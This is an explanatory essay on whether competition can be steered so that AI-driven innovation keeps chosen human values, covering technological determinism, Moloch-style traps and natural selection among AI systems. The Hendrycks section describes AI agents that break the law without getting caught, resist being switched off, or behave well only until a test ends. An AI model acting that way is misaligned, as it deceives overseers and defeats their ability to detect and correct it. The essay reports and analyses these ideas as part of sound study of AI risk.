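# Can competition be steered so that AI-driven innovation preserves chosen human values?

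## What it means for competition to override a value

Competition among firms, armies and states tends to reward whatever gives an advantage. A group that adopts a stronger weapon, a cheaper process or a tighter way of organising can outcompete a group that declines it, even if both would have preferred that nobody adopt it. Historians, economists and philosophers of technology have argued for decades about how much social change follows this pattern and how much people can do about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the argument pressing again, because refusing it could put almost any kind of competitor at a disadvantage. The question is whether a value can last when those who hold it have rivals who gain by dropping it, and whether people can shape new technology so that it does.

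An everyday case shows the difficulty. Two haulage firms carry freight for the same town. Drivers on very long shifts have more crashes, but they also move more goods per lorry, so a firm that allows long shifts can undercut its rival. Both owners dislike the practice. Suppose that monthly profits, in thousands of pounds, come out like this:

| | Firm B limits shifts | Firm B allows long shifts |
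|---|---|---|
| **Firm A limits shifts** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 15 |
| **Firm A allows long shifts** | A earns 15, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

The owner of Firm A would give up £2,000 a month to avoid running tired drivers, so she subtracts 2 from her profit when her firm allows long shifts. She still does better by allowing them, whatever B does. She gets 13 instead of 10 if B limits shifts, and 4 instead of 3 if B allows long ones. B's owner feels as she does and reasons the same way. Both owners still care about tired drivers, but they both allow long shifts and end up with 4 each, when they would have had 10 each if both had limited shifts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

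If each owner would pay 4 to avoid long shifts, an owner still gains by switching to them first (11 against 10) but loses by following a rival who has switched (2 against 3). One firm then allows long shifts while the other limits them and earns a fifth of its rival's profit. If both owners would pay more than 5, both limit shifts and the problem disappears. But if each firm needs 5 a month to repay the loans on its lorries, a firm that limits shifts earns only 3 against a rival that does not, so one competitor with weaker scruples is enough to put it out of business, however strongly its owner feels.

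### Four terms

A chosen value is something people endorse on reflection and want to keep even when keeping it means having less wealth or power. Examples range from small ones, such as rested drivers, to large ones, such as human self-government and the avoidance of suffering. Habits that people would happily drop after thinking about them don't count.

An actor that keeps a value gives up some competitive advantage. Firm A gives up 5 by limiting shifts while its rival also limits them, and 3 once the rival has stopped, so the loss depends on what others do as well as on the value. It also depends on technology. A cheap camera that wakes a drowsy driver would reduce the loss by letting a firm run somewhat longer shifts safely. When the value is the safety of an AI system, researchers often call this loss the alignment tax.

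Selection pressure is the tendency of competition to leave more resources with actors that have certain traits, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a bank may lend to the more profitable haulier without considering how much its drivers sleep. Value erosion is the gradual loss of a value because those who give it up gain an advantage over those who keep it. Selection pressure can exist without much erosion, for instance where keeping the value is only a small disadvantage or where those who keep it have savings to live on. Values can also fade for reasons unrelated to competition, so a claim of erosion needs evidence that dropping the value gave an advantage.

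### How a value is lost

Competition can override a value by eliminating the competitors who hold it or by making them imitate their rivals to survive. Firm A might go bankrupt, which would end its rule about shifts, or its owner might drop the rule and keep her lorries. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI developer Google DeepMind, described both outcomes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said that once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, pressure from that group eventually makes the others adopt it or lose their resources.

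A value can also disappear because people come to want something else. A manager who joined Firm A after the change has never known a limit on shifts and sees no reason for one, so he never had to give up anything he cared about. *When AI builds itself*, an essay on using AI to develop AI from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes a comment that suggests how this could begin unnoticed. An Anthropic employee recalls that work used to run on small favours between colleagues, each of which made them a little more aware of each other. Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, the employee writes, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration." This is one person's impression, and the employee still misses those exchanges, though someone hired later might not.

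The difference matters for anyone who hopes to get a value back. If firms have only imitated their rivals, their owners still want short shifts and would return to them at once if their rivals had to do the same. Bankruptcy is harder to reverse, although someone else may found a new firm on the old principle. When people's wants have changed, no one still wants the value, and from the outside the change may look the same as moral progress. People have also dropped values because they found good reasons to. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the people who changed would endorse how it happened, and historical records seldom show that.

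### What steering can change

Steering is deliberate action that changes which technologies people develop, in what order or how fast they develop them, or on what terms they use them. Writers on AI policy often group these changes under words such as "control" or "slowdown", but each requires a different kind of power.

To change the direction of innovation, someone has to make one line of research more rewarding than another. A government might fund rail freight, or tax crashes so heavily that engineers start work on drowsiness sensors. This takes money or the power to tax, and one rich country or foundation can do a lot without anyone else's consent.

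The order of inventions matters too, and the sensor should reach the market before the faster lorry. Money alone can't ensure this. The funder has to foresee which inventions will be dangerous and which protective, and needs enough influence over both research programmes to speed one up or slow the other down. A funder who guesses wrong may bring the dangerous invention to market sooner.

Pace is the hardest of the four to change alone, at least when the aim is to slow it. Anyone can slow their own work, but slowing a technology requires control over everyone who could go faster, or over an input they all need.

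Law, licensing or contracts can set terms of use after the invention. Suppose the town fines any firm that allows long shifts £6,000 a month. In the table, 15 becomes 9 and 6 becomes 0, and even an owner who doesn't care about tired drivers now limits shifts. Enforcing such terms requires authority over the users and a way to catch cheats. If Firm B can escape the fine by registering its lorries across the border, the rule binds only Firm A, which is then no better off than when it relied on its owner's conscience.

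### Why AI sharpens the question

Until now, rulers have needed soldiers, taxpayers and clerks to compete, and firms have needed workers, which has given ordinary people some power over both. If a haulage firm treats its drivers badly enough, they will stop driving. AI may come to do much of the work, research and administration that rulers and firms have relied on people to do, and that would weaken people's power over them.

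Innovation does not necessarily make every value more expensive to uphold. The same invention can make one value cheaper to uphold and remove what supported another. A self-driving lorry never gets tired, so the harm in the example disappears, and the safer practice may even be the cheaper one. But the drivers lose whatever leverage they had over pay, the firm's other conduct and local politics.

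Speed is a further reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. According to the paper, total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the two are of similar size, research as a whole would speed up sharply. Mathematics and computer science would advance quickly, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would advance more slowly.

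Human decisions would not keep up with the pace of invention. In the paper's thought experiment, the last hundred years bring the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People trying to steer competition would have less time to notice that a value is slipping, agree on a response and write the rule. The forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because it extrapolates trends in computing and algorithms that could flatten, and it concerns what AI might do once it can replace researchers.

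Some measurements exist for the AI developers themselves, but most come from the developers. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that Claude's share of contributions had passed 90% by September, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution", and that Anthropic warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

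Code is only part of the job. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research. He calculated that a researcher's effective output would more than double if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues dispute the assumptions.

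A second self-reported figure covers research as well as code. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August, up from about 1% in March (Vlădescu, 2026, *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work while a person supervises, and Anthropic classed none of the work as fully autonomous. The method calls for some caution because Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution. One set of Claude agents picked out about 15,000 activities from internal messages and documents, another investigated how each had been done, and a third scored the AI's part on a six-level scale.

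The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, after an eleven-week investigation, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Even this assessment relies on Anthropic's own index and internal data, and the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

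Anthropic still needs people. Its staff grew more than fivefold, from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, while Claude took over the coding. People also still choose the goals. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. On this evidence, AI has taken over a great deal of the execution but much less of the decision-making, which matters most for steering competition.

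Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) then interpreted the company's listing documents as showing that it will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use its models to build their successors. A company has reasons to stress competition when it addresses investors, so the documents may overstate how much competition constrains Anthropic. Even so, its position resembles that of the haulier in the table who would limit shifts if the other firm did.

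### Where the views part

There are five broad views on what to expect and what to do. Some think military and economic competition limits which ways of living can last, and that people can choose deliberately only where competition is weak. Others think AI will turn competition against people, who would gradually lose influence as firms and states stop needing them (gradual disempowerment), unless someone manages to constrain the competitors. More hopeful writers expect good values to survive because the people who hold them can copy any strategy that brings others influence. Many economists of innovation favor policy, since subsidies, taxes and rules can change what people find worthwhile to invent. Finally, some reject the aim of preserving chosen values, because a generation that fixed its values for the future might entrench its own mistakes, a danger known as lock-in.

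People disagree about how strong selection is. A firm that gives up growth to honour a value fails at once if its loans fall due every month, but with savings or loyal customers it could hold out for years. It is an open question which case better describes a state or an AI developer. People also disagree about how much growth is lost by honouring a value. If an actor loses 1% of its growth, it may last a long time; if it loses half, it probably will not, unless some invention narrows the gap. Whether rivals can be held to the same rules is a separate question. Someone could think that selection is fierce and that honouring values greatly slows growth, yet remain fairly optimistic, provided that all the competing firms can be fined and an inspector can read their logbooks.

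No measurement will settle the remaining disagreement, which is over who may choose. The table lists profits for the two owners but leaves out the effects on the drivers, the customers who get cheaper freight when shifts are long, and the people in other cars. If the owners agreed to limit shifts and raise prices together, they would protect a value, but the town might reasonably question their right to make that decision for everyone affected.

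## The view that competition settles the outcome

Whether the two haulage owners had a right to decide for the whole town matters only if they had a choice. Some writers think that whole societies have very little choice. They argue that people invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever they prefer, and that a society that refuses a useful invention loses ground to one that accepts it. Scholars call this family of views technological determinism. Its proponents think that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

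### An old dispute

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to that remark and its revival to *Do Machines Make History?*, an essay by the American economist Heilbroner (1967). Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill because people can master nature by only one main route. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that progress comes in small steps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He thought this evidence made a fixed sequence plausible but did not prove it.

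His explanation was that an invention needs skills and industries as well as an idea. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, because a useful engine required people who could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effects on society. A factory needs workers who keep to a timetable and managers who coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the United States and the Soviet Union ran similar factories under opposed political systems. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but said he could not tell whether a capitalist or a commissar would be in charge of them. He also thought rewards affect where technology advances. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and England but became established in America,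 where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He saw determinism mainly as a problem of a particular period, in which markets had unleashed technical change and public bodies had barely learned to guide it.

A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, rejected even this much. As Allan Dafoe recounted in his interview with 80,000 Hours, they complained that "technology" is an abstraction nobody encounters. A historian who studies the early bicycle finds people with competing designs, many dead ends and no agreement about what a bicycle is for. The constructivists also worried, on political grounds, that people who call a technology inevitable excuse themselves from responsibility for it. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable and treats this belief as an obstacle to democratic choice.

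Jasanoff (2021), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, criticised determinism by examining how the inventions of the Industrial Revolution affected Bengal's textile industry. The case is ambiguous because British mills made cheaper cloth, but Bengal's weavers also had no government of their own to tax the imports, since a British company governed Bengal. A determinist could answer that the British governed Bengal because they were the stronger competitors.

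### Dafoe's levels of selection

Dafoe began his doctoral studies in a constructivist department but was dissatisfied because he wanted to explain trends that run for centuries. In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, he argued that constructivists and technological determinists could both be right, but about different scales. He calls his theory military–economic adaptationism because a way of living has to survive both military and economic competition.

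He starts by observing that researchers who study individual decisions tend to conclude that people chose, while those who study long periods tend to conclude that people had little choice. In the 80,000 Hours interview he compared them to people studying water. One has shown that wind makes ripples, another that stones make waves, and a third has noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the moon because they can't see it pulling, but the third still has to explain how it pulls.

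In Dafoe's explanation, selection works at several levels. The environment is at the top, followed by military and economic competition, then culture, with psychology and local circumstances at the bottom. People choose freely at the lower levels, within limits that the higher ones set. Someone who invents a new kind of art can make whatever she likes in her own studio, but to spread it everywhere she needs money and the tolerance of other groups. A whole way of living must succeed in economic competition to get the resources that sustain it. A prosperous society may still be conquered by a better-armed neighbour, and a well-armed one may exhaust its land.

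Dafoe argued that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt technologies, in reply to the old saying that technology only opens a door and forces nobody to walk through. One of his examples comes from the historian Thomas Hughes's account of British electricity. Britain kept many small local power stations, which arguably suited its preference for local government, until the extra cost became excessive and it moved towards a national grid.

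The theory allows for more variety than the word "determinism" suggests. Several ways of living may produce enough wealth and power to survive, and a value can survive in any of them if keeping it doesn't reduce that wealth or power. British voters lost some local control over electricity but kept electing local councils. The theory doesn't establish how many values would reduce wealth or power if kept.

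One objection is that governments rarely fight for survival. Most British housing policy, for example, has nothing to do with the risk of invasion. Dafoe answers that people respond to a threat long before it arrives. Just as aircraft engineers use wind tunnels to find a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane, governments and firms imagine losing and reform themselves in advance. If so, a historian reading a ministry's papers would find many officials worrying about threats but few actual wars.

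This makes the theory harder to test. As Dafoe acknowledges, the papers might look the same if the officials had absorbed an ideology of growth or military greatness. The officials may also overestimate a rival and give up a value unnecessarily, and afterwards it will look as if competition had required it. The clearest test would be a society that rejected a powerful technology and only much later met a rival that had kept it, which is why Dafoe studied Tokugawa Japan.

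Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics. Selection can also be slow. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that technologies with very many uses, such as electricity and the computer, affect military strength broadly and after a delay, largely by making the rest of the economy more productive. If AI behaves like electricity, a country that adopts it cautiously may have many years before a rival can exploit the difference, but it may have far fewer if AI speeds up research as much as some forecasters expect.

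### Must everyone invent the same things?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a much stronger claim. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay its arrival at the valley floor. The most detailed published reply comes from Luke Drago. Both sides also have a product to promote. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI for individual users.

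Barnett and colleagues begin, as Heilbroner did, with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that such multiple discoveries were normal and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

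These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies that would pay for it, and Whittle and von Ohain both lived in countries that were rearming. The pairs therefore don't show what inventors would have produced if governments and customers had wanted something else. Governments that try to steer innovation usually do it by changing what inventors get paid for, and Heilbroner had already accepted that this works.

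AI itself is a disputed case. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that there was enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 by around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the industry grew out of choices that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer.

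On timing, Dafoe's view is closer to Mechanize's. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pointed out that the basic methods for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough for them to be of much use. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have found what worked. If so, Google and the donors changed the date by years rather than decades, though this can't be tested.

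### Spain, the Aztecs and the wheel

The essay's second argument concerns societies that developed apart. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities on rectangular grids and used currency. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

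Drago points to the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on children's toys but did not use to move goods, even where they had built wide, straight roads. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and because the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them to carts. The historians' explanation may be better than he allows, since a cart is much less useful without an ox and llamas lived in the Andes, far from the Aztecs. But his example counts against the claim that the same invention always prevails. Porters carried the goods for centuries, and no neighbouring society had carts to outcompete them with. Dafoe's theory can easily accommodate this, because it predicts that people have a choice where competitive pressure is weak.

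The differences between Aztec and Spanish society reveal more about chosen values than the similarities do. The two peoples had different languages, traditions and gods, and an Aztec priest would surely have valued his gods more than the street grid. Government is a harder case for anyone who hopes to preserve self-rule, because both peoples had ended up under kings and nobles without any contact with each other. This suggests that large farming states tended towards hierarchy. It doesn't show that every later economy must, and Heilbroner's comparison of American and Soviet factories is a reason to doubt that.

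The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which began in 1519, supports determinism better than the similarities between the two societies do. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, and the Spanish suppressed the Aztec religion. But this was displacement, the process that Dafoe describes, and the two peoples had not converged on shared values beforehand. Disease and the Spaniards' Indigenous allies also contributed heavily to the victory, so the conquest is a poor measure of what better technology achieved by itself.

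Drago also makes the more general complaint that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. If a technology spreads, Mechanize can say its advantage was decisive, and if people neglect it, Mechanize can say the advantage was too small. He is right about any version that judges the advantage only after the outcome is known. Mechanize could avoid this by naming in advance technologies that offer a large, quick advantage, predicting how soon rival states will have to adopt them, and counting a long refusal as evidence against the theory.

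### Restraint and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can limit a technology when a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price. They use this to explain why nuclear power declined in the United States while nuclear weapons persisted. They set human cloning aside because any competitive benefit would take decades to appear. They argue that control failed where a technology had no good substitute. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

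In these three cases, one or a few governments tried to stop others from using something that already existed. They are weaker evidence of what happens when all the main competitors agree to hold back. Competition also advanced some values here. The printing press helped Protestants spread their beliefs, and encryption protected people's privacy from the state. Since a failure of control can advance values that some people chose, showing that competition erodes values would require different examples.

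Drago accepts that substitutes matter and argues that people can create them. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal for a long time, but governments and investors supported them anyway because they foresaw the damage from coal, and renewable energy now competes on cost. A determinist would probably reply that no country had to accept less electricity or a weaker army for long, and that the change took decades. Both points seem right, but people might still be able to steer AI in the same way if someone can build a less harmful form that is nearly as useful.

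### Assistants against replacements

Drago's candidate is AI that helps people do their jobs. The last argument from Barnett and colleagues is that such AI will lose to AI that does the whole job. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but if robots can do all the cleaning, a manufacturer can build a thousand and clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

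Suppose that cleaning a room takes £20 of a person's time. A robot now does the cleaning and a person only inspects the result, which takes 1% as long and costs 20p. If the robot costs £2 a room, the inspection adds 10% to the bill. If the robot's cost falls to 20p, the same inspection doubles the bill. The person's share of the work hasn't changed, but a firm that drops the inspection now gains a much larger percentage cost advantage over its rivals. Unless inspections prevent expensive mistakes, or customers or the law insist on them, the pressure to remove the last person grows as robots get cheaper.

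Drago expects AI that assists people to stay competitive for a long time. He argues that companies serving individual users can improve their products sooner, because these users outnumber large employers and give faster feedback, and that people will pay heavily for tools that keep them employable. He adds that the few researchers who can advance the field could work on something else. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add half a billion more.

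The Meta story can also support the other side, since the researcher did eventually accept. When Drago wrote, AI agents were still clumsy, and he could say that AI that assists people was plainly more useful than AI that replaces them. But Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, though still under supervision, suggests that replacement will come sooner than he expected. Drago also concedes that if too many people lose their incomes before the assisting tools mature, those people won't be able to pay for the tools. His strategy therefore depends on an early start.

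### What "only delay" concedes

Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it altogether. That leaves both the pace and the terms of use open to steering. Pace matters to Barnett and colleagues, who want full automation soon because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Drago finds it odd to recruit people for an inevitable cause, and compares Mechanize to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution that he thought history guaranteed. But someone can consistently believe that something will certainly happen and work to make it happen earlier, provided they accept that people can influence the date.

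The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Ten more years might be enough to develop a safety method, or to pass a law while voters still have the economic power to demand one. If nobody uses the time, the delay only postpones cures, and people who could have been saved will die. If only the more careful countries slow down, the others may set the rules.

Terms of use matter even more to Mechanize's own case. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed there was a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100, in which case people would need some other income. Mechanize argues, in another post Drago quotes, that the gains from automation will probably be widely shared, because rich countries already redistribute income on a massive scale even though the wealthy have reason to oppose it. Drago points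 instead to the many oil states whose rulers have invested little in their citizens because they need little of their labour.

Mechanize's optimism therefore depends on the kind of political choice that it plays down when it argues for determinism. If competition forces every country to automate, it might also favour countries that spend less on citizens whose work they no longer need. Mechanize can reply that redistribution costs little in a very rich economy, which may be true. But it would then be accepting that a society can keep a value it cares about when the cost is low enough, and the disagreement would be about how high the cost is.

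### Where Dafoe still sees a choice

Dafoe agrees with Mechanize that a society can push back against people who try to change it, sometimes as hard as they push. But he
 drew a different lesson from this in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that people who want to shape history should learn where the resistance is strong so they can put their effort elsewhere.

One good time to try to steer the outcome is at the start of a large investment. Once a country has built its cities around cars, it can't easily return to dense, walkable ones, so asking about side effects is more useful before the roads exist. Another good time is during a crisis, when a great deal can depend on the ideas and character of the few people making decisions. Dafoe gave this as a reason for joining Google DeepMind, where he could advise its leaders from the inside. The reasoning fits his theory, though it is also what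 one would expect from someone who works for a competitor in the race.

Dafoe applies the same test to AI safety. Customers want AI systems that follow instructions, so companies would have worked on this anyway, and he suggests that early safety researchers may have advanced some of the methods by only a couple of years. But customers may not notice when an AI system hides its real aims, and so may not pay anyone to solve that problem until the systems are already dangerous. By his reasoning, extra effort is most useful on problems like this, although he has doubts about how far anyone can change the order in which technologies arrive.

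Dafoe differs most from Mechanize over where the constraint comes from. Barnett and colleagues attribute it to physical limits and economic incentives, which they treat as fixed. Dafoe attributes much of it to rivalry, and relations between rivals can change. He told 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of even imperfectly controlled AI to what was safe. Such coordination is hard, according to his theory, because each state that considers holding back has to take into account what the others will do.

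## The view that AI turns competition against people unless rivals are bound

Some philosophers and AI researchers think competition has been tolerable mainly because states and firms have needed ordinary people, and that AI could end that need. Much of their argument resembles Dafoe's account of how rivalry limits a society's choices, but they expect the limits to become far worse for people once the rivals no longer need them. Most conclude that someone has to bind the competitors, though they disagree about who could do it safely.

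### Beings that enjoy life and beings that only compete

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He challenged the common assumption that evolution tends to produce better forms of life as well as more complex ones, describing two scenarios in which intelligent life grows more capable while everything worth caring about disappears.

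In one scenario, minds that run on computers hire specialised modules to think for them, first for arithmetic, then for language and finally for personal decisions. Each hire makes a mind more competitive, but the eventual result is a very productive economy with nobody conscious left in it, a world Bostrom later described as a Disneyland with no children.

In the other scenario, conscious beings survive but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that people enjoy music, humour and dancing partly because these once helped their ancestors show off their health and intelligence. If future minds can prove their abilities with less effort, a mind that still spends time on music will have fewer resources for copying itself than one that doesn't. Bostrom calls the beings that enjoy life eudaemonic agents and contrasts them with agents that only maximise their own spread. He presents both scenarios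 as possibilities, which is enough to show that nobody should rely on evolution to preserve what people value.

His remedy is to tax agents that only compete and subsidize those that enjoy life, which could let the latter survive. But a country that did this alone would fall behind one that didn't. Bostrom therefore argued that lasting control might require a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making body at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) added that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It is attractive because it could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable for many independent powers.

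### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander brought similar ideas to a much wider audience in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He named the problem after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In what he calls a multipolar trap, people competing for one thing can each gain by sacrificing something else, and once one does, the others have to follow or lose. The two haulage owners are in such a trap. *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's selection from the essay, sorts his examples into prisoner's dilemmas, such as overfishing, and races to the bottom.

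Alexander also tries to explain why these traps haven't already destroyed everything people value. Competitors with resources to spare can keep some scruples. Exploitation has physical limits, since even a slave-owner has to let people eat and sleep. Firms have to please customers and attract workers, so pursuing profit partly serves both groups. And people can coordinate by agreeing on laws. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these protections, because machines don't need sleep and may replace the workers whom firms now have to attract. He thinks technology could either help or hinder coordination.

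The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. In the haulage example, strong scruples stopped the owners from allowing long shifts but mild ones didn't, which suggests that the outcome depends on the size of the temptation. A little generosity can therefore preserve a value when keeping it requires little sacrifice, but it can't help a firm that will miss its loan payments. AI systems may lack even that generosity unless someone trains it into them.

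### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, asks which AI systems would spread if nobody restrained the competition. Hendrycks points out that natural selection requires only the three conditions identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin, not genes, and argues that AI will meet all three.

Natural selection requires variation, meaning that individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because an army and an advertising firm want different things from them, and because a varied group usually makes better decisions than a single system. Selection also requires retention, meaning that each generation resembles the last. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train from scratch they reuse designs and data. The third requirement is differential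 fitness, meaning that some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt the systems that work best, and developers copy those systems.

Selection also favours traits that users don't want. A system that merely appears useful will spread, as will one that its owner finds inconvenient to switch off. Hendrycks gives the example of two companies that use AI agents. One tells its agent not to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it.

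He calls the resulting behaviour selfish, by which he means that an AI system spreads at people's expense, even if it has no selfish motives. He includes systems that put people out of work without "knowing" what a person is. This makes his conclusion easier to reach than it sounds, because a spreadsheet that replaced a clerk would also count, though people don't fear losing control of civilisation to spreadsheets. The dangerous cases, in which an agent deceives people or resists control, need separate evidence.

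Hendrycks also considers whether the kinds of cooperation found in nature would protect people. Animals help those who can return the favour, but people may have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to each other than to humans. Groups of cooperators can defeat groups of cheats, but a group would keep people only if it gained from having them. Hendrycks then considers the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. This would protect people only if reason revealed moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the AI acted on them. He considers it reckless to rely on all three.

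### Wild animals or farm animals?

The obvious objection is that people select AI systems as breeders select animals. Wolves became dangerous under natural selection, but people bred dogs from them by keeping the gentle ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made this case against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argue that developers choose with foresight and can select for obedience, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems. They agree with him that AI systems could be very dangerous if they escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves.

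Suppose that 99 of every 100 AI agents obey the law and one does not. In each round of development, firms increase the number of law-abiding agents by 10% and the number of lawbreakers by 20%. The ratio of lawbreakers to law-abiding agents then grows by about 9% a round, and the two groups are equal in size after about 53 rounds. That gives people about half a century to respond if a round takes a year, but less than four and a half years if it takes a month.

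Now suppose inspectors catch and remove some of the lawbreakers in each round. If they catch one in twelve, the lawbreakers grow by only 10%, the same rate as the law-abiding agents. If they catch more, the law-abiding agents grow faster. Breeding can therefore overcome quite a large competitive advantage, provided the breeders can recognise the bad trait and want to remove it.

Hendrycks doubts that developers will reliably notice a harmful trait in an AI agent or want to remove it. An agent that can detect a test can behave well until the test ends, and developers under competitive pressure tend to choose whatever keeps them in business. Farmed chickens illustrate his point better than dogs do. Farmers have bred them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking, though presumably few farmers wanted lame birds. Hendrycks adds that one developer's restraint doesn't stop another from building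 a more selfish system. People may also be unable to withdraw an agent once they depend on it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet to redesign it more securely.

These replies show that human choice doesn't automatically replace natural selection, but not that natural selection will override it. Hendrycks himself writes that selection would be weak if AI systems adapted slowly, differed little and faced little competition. Competition is strong, but a handful of companies train the most capable models, and many agents run on copies of them. AI systems therefore vary less than a comparison with wild animals suggests, and inspectors have fewer places to look.

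### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves steadily, no system seeks power, and each one does what its owner asks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dangers systemic because they arise from how AI fits into society rather than from one system's misbehaviour.

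People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because all three depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a large economy or state that could do without humans.

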